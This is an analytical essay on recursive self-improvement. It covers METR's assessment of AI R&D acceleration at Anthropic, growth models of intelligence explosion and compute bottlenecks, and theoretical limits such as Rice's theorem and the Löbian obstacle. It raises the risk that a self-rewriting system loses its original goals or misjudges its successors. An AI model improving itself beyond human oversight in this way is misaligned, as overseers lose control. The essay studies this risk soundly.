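METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

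### METR's access to Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its own estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team did about as much work as two and a half full-time people and held around 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. It also examined several kinds of internal data:

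- benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models
- the compute used in training, and the efficiency of training algorithms
- the number of staff, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- the amount of code that staff produced, and spending on AI agents
- staff surveys, and Anthropic's own analyses and forecasts

Anthropic refused a few requests for data. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records of what they could do.

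The result depends heavily on those models. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Including the internal models makes it much harder to argue that Anthropic made one jump in 2026 and otherwise kept to its old pace. Someone who looks only at public models can make that argument, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

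Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what had been redacted.

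Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both concerns may be genuine, but the redactions mean outsiders can check METR's headline figures only in part. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

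METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

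### The estimate of a doubled rate

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. This is the judgement of most of the team, and it takes account of the evidence Anthropic removed.

The published part of the case rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, so researchers can compare models from different years. For example, if Anthropic's models had been gaining 10 points a year before October 2025, a rate 1.9 times as high would add 19 points in the following year.

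| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produce the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

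METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's own index may have scored its earlier models too low, exaggerating the later rise, which would count against a doubling. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, making Anthropic's progress look small by comparison, which would support a doubling.

The choice of tasks could also affect the result. For economic reasons, benchmarks tend to use tasks that a program can score, and METR warns that progress on these may exaggerate progress on other work. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic's index contains more coding tasks than Epoch's, and more agentic tasks, in which a system has to carry out many steps by itself. He considers these skills more important for a feedback loop, so Anthropic's index may be a better guide to ability in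 AI research than to general ability. Systems also already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks.

Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling in September conflicts less with METR's than it first appears to. Two of the three unreleased models finished training in August or later. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's report on its model Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. A few models can therefore move the estimate above or below "nearly double", which is a good reason not to treat 2 as a precise measurement.

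### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. If the rate has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

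People still lead the work. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Staff described "signs of life", early hints that such contributions might come soon. METR therefore mostly measured the effect of good assistants on human researchers.

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The team had initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since AI research faces diminishing returns and depends heavily on growth in compute. That makes it less likely that METR found an acceleration simply because it was looking for one.

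*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation, that Anthropic may simply have benefited from a new training method a year after OpenAI did. Progress at the frontier of the public Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The change appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the frontier as a whole didn't speed up a second time.

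This fits the public data well, and nobody credits AI assistants, which were much less capable in 2024, with OpenAI's speed-up that year. It also creates a difficulty for METR's account. If Anthropic's rate has been steady since late 2025, and AI's share of the speed-up has grown, the other causes must have weakened at about the same time. That could have happened, or the rate may have kept rising during the year. METR does mention signs that some growth rates have recently increased further. The public data contain too few models to show which happened, but the redacted evidence might help.

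### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI rates its model GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, a model reaches this level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024.

The definition concerns the help researchers receive, so a company could meet it without any measured change in how fast its models improve. An engineer working for a researcher can write code and run experiments while the researcher chooses the questions and judges the results. The rating is therefore consistent with what METR found at Anthropic, but it doesn't independently confirm a doubling.

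The next level, "Critical", is closer to an intelligence explosion. A model would reach it by outperforming human research scientists as an autonomous agent, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which uses a different baseline, is a factor of 2.

### Naam's reading of the measurements

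In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but doubts that the process is close to runaway growth. He draws partly on OpenAI's data about real research tasks, which he reads as showing that AI can automate only short stretches of research and that newer models have made little progress on these tasks. If he is right, rising benchmark scores overstate how much of a researcher's job a model can do.

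Naam also saw no acceleration in overall AI progress. METR's report is the strongest evidence against this part of his case, because it includes models he could not have known about. But it covers only one company, and the broader comparison's figure of 1.4 is much closer to his view than 1.9 is. METR's report also doesn't address his reading of OpenAI's research tasks.

Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, though he says better data could change his mind. Even if METR's doubling is right, it doesn't refute this estimate, because METR measured how much faster Anthropic's models improve with AI's help, while Naam's estimate concerns how much each improvement adds to the next.

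## When feedback turns into runaway growth

METR measured how much faster one company's models were improving, but whether that growth keeps speeding up depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. Economists have an equation for this, which researchers now apply to AI. Charles Jones published a version in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth.

### The growth equation

Let A be a system's capability and L the amount of research labour spent on improving it. Capability grows at the rate

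dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace, and λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, it multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, perhaps because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as capability rises. For a team of fixed size, each doubling of capability takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

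Now suppose that AI does the research and supplies labour in proportion to its capability. We can then replace L with A:

dA/dt = c · A^λ · A^(1−β) = c · A^(1+δ), where δ = λ − β

The feedback exponent, δ, determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. Integrating from A to 2A gives the time for one doubling:

T = A^(−δ) · (1 − 2^(−δ)) / (cδ)

Only the factor A^(−δ) depends on capability, so each doubling takes 2^(−δ) times as long as the last. If δ is zero, every doubling takes the same time.

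Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If δ is 0.2, the next takes 10.4 months and the one after that 9.1. These times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only about 93 months in total, including the first 12. If δ is −0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The table shows how far these cases diverge, counting ten doublings as a thousandfold gain.

| Feedback exponent | First thousandfold gain | Second | Third |
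|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.2 | 5.8 years | 1.4 years | 4 months |
| δ = 0 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| δ = −0.2 | 20 years | 81 years | 323 years |

No real quantity can double forever, so the equation must stop applying at some point. The table also shows that a positive exponent doesn't make growth fast right away. With δ at 0.2, the first thousandfold gain takes nearly six years, and growth compresses years of progress into months only after that.

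For a Go program, L doesn't depend on A, because AlphaGo Zero's skill at Go adds nothing to the labour of improving its design. There is no feedback loop, so δ doesn't apply. Growth follows the original equation with fixed inputs and slows whenever β is above zero. The Hex experiments fit this pattern, with each doubling of strength taking twice as long as the last, which corresponds to a β of 1.

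### Why one doubling of the rate is not an explosion

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which is a single change in the rate. Suppose a new tool doubles c, so that the next doubling of capability takes 6 months instead of 12. If δ is −0.2, the doublings after it take 6.9, 7.9, 9.1, 10.4 and then 12 months, which is the old pace. If δ is 0.2, they take 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 and 3.4 months. After two doublings, including the 6-month one, the two cases are less than two months apart, so it would be hard to tell them apart from early data.

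A company that hires more people and buys more chips will speed up even without feedback from its models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

They also explain how real feedback can produce a "growth spurt" that ends. Suppose training a model requires two processes, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and the compute they use adds up:

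1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI helps to improve only A₂. If both start at 1, doubling A₂ raises overall efficiency by 33%. Doubling it again adds 20%, and a third doubling adds 11%. However much A₂ improves, overall efficiency can't reach twice its starting value because A₁ stays the same, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as running a model more efficiently, and to help less with designing new kinds of network. A spurt would then last until the parts that AI can't improve account for most of the resources used.

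World population forecasts show the risk of assuming that accelerating growth will continue. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that projected an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can't easily measure λ and β separately, but they can estimate their ratio. If capability and research effort both grow at steady rates, the extra effort must exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, then equals the growth rate of capability divided by the growth rate of effort. The feedback exponent is positive when this ratio is above 1.

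In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the returns for AI software and argued that they could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI has taken over AI research. They also argued that an explosion from software alone is plausible. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then modelled the speed and size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Both works draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

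Cunningham and colleagues use a longer chain of cause and effect. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

Here efficiency means how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year. They put the last term at 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's ECI score. For runaway growth, the middle term must then be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise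 research effort by more than about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for runaway growth, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point over those 16 points.

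On these figures, the feedback is a little over half as strong as runaway growth requires. Naam estimates a much larger gap, with the feedback needing to become 5 to 10 times stronger. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, or about 4% per point, the feedback would have to be about three and a half times stronger.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and their formula gives a different threshold for each. The table uses their assumption that research inputs triple every year.

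| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. The tenfold figure covers all the methods used to build a model, while the 2.5-fold and threefold figures cover only the first stage of training. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the return. The calculation can't show which side of the threshold AI companies are on, but it identifies the quantities that would determine this.

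An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. On the central figures, AI would meet the condition if it doubled research effort over fewer than about 4.5 points. In Anthropic's polls, staff reported a doubling in productivity between Claude Mythos 5 and a later internal model, but METR regards those polls as very weak evidence. Staff productivity is only part of research effort, because experiments also need compute.

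### When compute is scarce

The growth equation so far has labour as its only input, but AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If AI supplies a million extra researchers and no extra chips, progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Suppose a laboratory has 20 ideas for a better training method and enough compute for five tests. With more researchers, it could study the ideas first, rule out the 15 least promising and test the rest, substituting labour for compute. But if nobody can tell which ideas are promising without a full-size test, extra researchers only add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

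Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, illustrates the extremes with left and right shoes, which are no use without each other, and butter and margarine, which can replace each other. Two inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The next table shows how much research output rises when a laboratory multiplies its labour but not its compute, using the standard formula with equal weight on the two inputs.

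| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

When σ is 0.5, output never quite doubles no matter how many researchers the laboratory adds, but when σ is 2, it keeps rising almost in proportion to the number of researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this implies for runaway growth if AI can replace human researchers but the stock of chips is fixed:

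- If σ is above 1, the condition is λ > β, just as it was without compute.
- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of compute in research.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so ideas must get easier to find as capability rises.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. The middle condition can also reverse the outcome. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so δ is 0.2 and growth runs away when compute doesn't matter. If compute has a weight of 0.45, labour's exponent falls from 0.6 to 0.33, the feedback exponent becomes −0.07, and each doubling takes about 5% longer than the last.

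To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers look like substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

They then accounted for the need to run larger experiments as the largest models grow, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. They replaced the quantity of compute with the number of near-full-size experiments a company could afford. The cost of each experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and experiments strong complements.

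The data can't show which version is right, because they cover only 27 combinations of company and year, and many of the figures are rough. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that an error in their assumption could badly distort their second result.

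An experiment inside a company would give better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their progress. An easier option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Kwa's estimates for Anthropic show how research can speed up much less than coding output grows. He starts from the company's report that its staff merge eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and the other half is no faster, a standard formula gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output per researcher. Compute doesn't rise at the same rate, so he uses another researcher's suggestion that the overall speed of research grows as labour to the power of 0.55, which gives a speedup of about 1.8 times. Some of the extra code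 may also be verbose or barely useful, and Kwa's central guess for output per researcher is about 2.5 times. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

In practice, the stock of chips grows. Kwa puts the growth in compute at threefold a year. By his formula, this multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year even without better AI. Better models can also bring in revenue that pays for more chips, creating another feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could make growth accelerate if it is strong enough. They expect it to be slower than the software loop because it depends on investment and construction.

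Compute could block growth in another way, because some algorithmic advances only help large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which A is the level of algorithmic progress, T is training compute, and capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more compute, so machines that found excellent algorithms would still have to wait for chips.

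Human labour may be a less permanent bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, in which the share that only humans can do shrinks as technology improves. By Amdahl's law, cutting that share from 10% of the work to 1% raises the limit on the overall speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. The model leaves out compute bottlenecks, so it can't show that removing the human bottleneck would be enough for runaway growth.

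### What a narrow loop would accelerate

None of these conditions requires general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues separate a narrow capability, skill at improving algorithms, from the broad capabilities that affect the rest of the economy. Only the narrow one appears in the condition for algorithmic improvement to keep accelerating, so a system could meet it while remaining poor at law, medicine or running a business.

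Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms, and on whether that gain shrinks over time. The gain might shrink if scaling up models is enough to surpass people at optimising code, while other skills need data that nobody has collected. This is an economic version of Chalmers's link between G and H. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities, mainly in software, mathematics and other areas where results are easy to check. They add that a narrow system might discover how to learn from far less data, which could quickly improve everything else.

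### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked about returns long before anyone could measure them in AI companies. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) illustrates the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction died away if k was below 1. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

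The doubling took two minutes only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an AI system that has to wait for new chip factories grows slowly even if its returns are high, while one that can rewrite its software may complete many cycles in the same time.

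The reactor comparison is limited because a constant k above 1 produces only exponential growth, which corresponds to a δ of zero. For growth to be faster than exponential, k has to rise or the cycles have to get shorter as the system improves.

Yudkowsky also describes the opposing view, in which returns are logarithmic. A machine that invests a million units of thought then gains about 6 units of improvement (using base 10). Reinvesting those 6 units makes almost no difference, because the logarithm of 1,000,006 is still about 6. He calls this outcome a "fizzle". He also describes a middle position, which he attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy and no single system pulls far ahead.

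His own argument for high returns has two parts. The first is that human evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so further gains in intelligence apparently didn't require exponentially more selection. This suggests a low β in the growth equation.

The other part concerns L. People invented farming, science and computers, and each invention made later ones easier, but nobody could use these inventions to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to acquire more hardware, run faster and improve its algorithms. Yudkowsky therefore expects its growth curve to be much steeper than humanity's.

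The evolutionary evidence is weak, and Yudkowsky calls his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified". It compares two steps in one lineage, and conditions changed between them. Toolmaking and social life may have made intelligence more useful and so strengthened selection for it, which could hide a rising β just as a growing research budget can. The argument about reinvestment is stronger, because software can be copied and rewritten. But it establishes only that L can grow with A, and growth still slows if β is larger than λ.

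### The case for diminishing returns

Thorstad argues that β is large enough to matter. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Adjusted for inflation, drug companies gained over forty approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor companies kept up with Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, doubling transistor counts about every two years, but by the end a doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. Thorstad adds that using machines as researchers wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers.

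Thorstad uses the same evidence against Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a model in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. In that model, a machine's design effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, and each further unit of intelligence is easier to add than the last. Once the machine does nearly all the work, δ is 1. Thorstad points out that Bostrom based the model on computers improving at a steady rate under roughly constant effort, when the effort had in fact grown enormously.

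Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is right, but Moore's law is a poor example of returns too low for an explosion. Transistor counts that double every two years for 43 years double about 21.5 times, while an 18-fold increase in research effort is about 4.2 doublings. The return to research is the ratio of the two, about 5, which is far above the threshold of 1. If transistors had supplied research labour in proportion to their number, chip development would have accelerated despite the growing difficulty. But people designed the chips, and factories had to make them. The example shows that β is above zero but not that it is above λ. The estimates for AI software are much closer to the threshold.

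Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in compute brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence had grown as fast as hardware performance, he says, computers would be 33 million times more intelligent than they were 50 years ago.

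For chess and Go, much of this comes from the logarithmic Elo scale, but that explanation doesn't obviously work for weather forecasts. A better answer is that the loop doesn't need intelligence to grow in proportion to compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, even if none of them is smarter. But the extra copies may duplicate each other's work, which lowers λ, and they compete for the same experiments.

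Thorstad says that one process that can't be sped up is enough to slow the whole loop. Yudkowsky answers that a capable system, unlike a pile of uranium, will look for a way around whatever is slowing it down. That is plausible when the bottleneck is a badly designed experiment, which a better one can replace, but less convincing when it is a shortage of chips, because even the best plan for fixing that may take years to carry out.

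Thorstad argues that claims of such extraordinary growth need strong evidence and that their advocates haven't supplied it, though he doesn't claim that an explosion is impossible. The existing estimates support him on the lack of evidence, because small changes in the assumptions move the return to research from one side of the threshold to the other. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to justify confidence that growth will fizzle.

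François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, used science as evidence against runaway growth in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Scientific discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. Yet Chollet judged scientific progress to be roughly linear, even though the effort people put into it has grown exponentially. He also argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion.

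Yudkowsky's point about reinvestment is one reply to Chollet, since scientists have improved their tools but have never been able to copy or redesign themselves. Chollet's comparison also depends on how he measures progress. A steady series of discoveries may look linear when measured by their number and exponential when measured by what they make possible. His point about institutions is harder to dismiss. It would count heavily against a lone machine rewriting itself, but less against the process Drexler described, in which the improvement happens across a company of people, computers and AI systems.

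## Limits from the theory of computation

Estimates of the return to research are too uncertain to show whether feedback from AI would accelerate or die out. Some critics have looked for a firmer answer in mathematical theorems about what any program can do. The theorems are undisputed, but their relevance to self-improving systems is less clear.

### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A search method here is any rule for choosing which option to try next.

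Suppose a machine has three settings, and each either works or fails. This gives eight possible combinations, each a separate problem. Trying the settings in order finds a working one within two attempts in six of the eight problems. Trying them in reverse does equally well, and so does using the first result to decide what to try next. If the first setting fails, four problems remain, and each of the other settings works in two of them, so the failure doesn't help in choosing between them.

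Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses the theorem against a system that searches all possible mind designs for a better version of itself, with no information to narrow the search. A broader version of the argument is that a learner can get better at some problems only by getting worse at others, so general intelligence can't grow.

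The weak point of this argument is that it averages over all possible problems. Suppose each option consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, which gives about a million options. If each option either works or fails, there are 2^1,048,576 possible problems. Programs of up to 1,000 bits can generate fewer than 2^1,001 of them. Nearly all the rest are close to random noise, on which no method could do well. The problems people want to solve come from sources such as physical laws, the rules of games and computer code, which have a lot of structure. If a learner gets better at these problems and worse at predicting noise, it loses nothing useful.

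Searches for better programs are also guided by prior knowledge. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model proposes changes that a software engineer might make, which greatly narrows the search. The theorem also compares methods only by how many options they try, not by how long each option takes, so it doesn't apply to a program that does the same work faster.

Every learner still suits some problems better than others. For example, the 26 language models did worse than a simple counting rule on artificial streams of symbols. Yampolskiy raises the related difficulty of comparing two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker. Some changes are strictly improvements, such as a faster kernel that produces the same output, so he goes too far in concluding that none are. But a system that tries to raise its general ability will often have to trade one skill against another,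 and no theorem determines how much each skill is worth.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to properties of what a program computes, such as whether it plays good chess. No program can correctly decide in every case whether another program has such a property, unless every program has it or none does.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can always determine whether another will finish running. Suppose a checker could always identify good chess programs. Given any program P, one could write a new program that runs P first and then plays good chess. The new program plays good chess only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether P finishes. This contradicts Turing's result, so the checker can't exist.

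Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to self-improvement. The theorem covers the question of whether a successor performs above a given level. An evaluator that always gives an answer must therefore approve some successors that fall short of that level or reject some that exceed it.

A system may still be able to improve itself, because it doesn't have to judge every possible successor. It can accept the ones it is able to check and discard the rest, though it will miss some good ones. Yampolskiy similarly points out that the theorem applies to arbitrary programs, and that programs designed for a particular purpose can avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by running a successor for a limited number of steps and judging only what it does in that time, which is always possible.

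Testing can miss errors. A program that fails once in 1,000 attempts has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests. Passing them all is therefore good evidence that a program fails less often than once in 1,000 attempts, but only in situations like the ones tested. The Go program KataGo, for example, had played millions of games before anyone discovered that it couldn't defend a ring of stones.

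Small errors also build up over many rounds. If 1% of the changes a system accepts are harmful, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 accepted changes is harmful. Yampolskiy compares this to mutations accumulating in living things. Faults that do no visible harm are hard to detect, and enough of them might eventually cause a breakdown or lead the system to misjudge its successors. More testing reduces the risk, and an archive of earlier versions, like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, lets a system return to an earlier version. Neither guarantees success, but human engineers also make progress without guarantees.

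### The Löbian obstacle

A system that requires proof faces a different limit, Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can express ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a given statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true, because it could then prove every statement, including false ones.

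Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. Before building a successor that follows the same rule, it must prove that building it is safe. The successor's rule guarantees safe actions only if whatever the successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem prevents the first machine from proving that if both machines use the same axioms.

The machine could itself check every future action of its successor, but then it would have to do all the successor's reasoning in advance. It could instead give the successor weaker axioms, which it can prove sound. Each successor would have to do the same for the next machine, so the axioms would get weaker with every generation. If the original axioms were ten steps above the weakest useful set, the series would have to end after ten rewrites.

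Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. Zhang and colleagues mention a partial way around it, in which a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own reliability. In their own design, a system needs only approximate trust in its successor over a limited number of steps.

The obstacle matters most for designs like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which can rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It doesn't stop AlphaEvolve or the Darwin Gödel Machine, because they test their programs instead of relying on proofs. AI researchers also train new models without first proving that their own reasoning is sound. The obstacle therefore limits guarantees more than growth, by making it harder to be sure that a system will still have the same goals after thousands of rewrites.

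### The self-reference threshold

Another argument is that a system must understand itself to improve itself. Yampolskiy points out that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and suggests that a program might likewise be too complex for its own intelligence to grasp. He adds that a system would need all its memory to model itself, which would leave no room for the result.

The memory argument is weaker than it sounds, because a program can reproduce its own code without storing a full copy. An English sentence can do something similar:

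Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction again. Kleene's second recursion theorem generalises this by showing that, for any computable way of changing programs, there is a program that behaves exactly like its changed version. Programmers can therefore write a program that works on its own complete code. Predicting what that code will do is harder, since a full simulation usually takes at least as long as running it.

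In their July 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to design a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and produces a modified version. They were inspired by John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a critical size could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold, and that a system can keep modifying itself recursively without outside help only if it starts with an adequate description of itself and a way to simulate and change it.

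They prove that, in their formal model, a finite series of modifications can turn a program with this structure into any other program. Conversely, they prove that a self-contained program that can make any chosen change to itself must include a description of itself.

A system that can reach any program in principle may still be unable to find a better one in practice. The proof works by counting through every possible string of symbols, so reaching a particular 1,000-bit program could take about 2^1,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues also say that their structure doesn't guarantee improvement, which depends on how the program evaluates and changes itself.

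Zhang and colleagues don't think anyone has shown that current language models have crossed the threshold. The models can't read their own parameters, which are far too large to fit in the text a model can process at once. Studies have also reached different conclusions about how much access models have to information about themselves. In 2025, Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. The same year, Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no sign that they had special access to their own knowledge of language.

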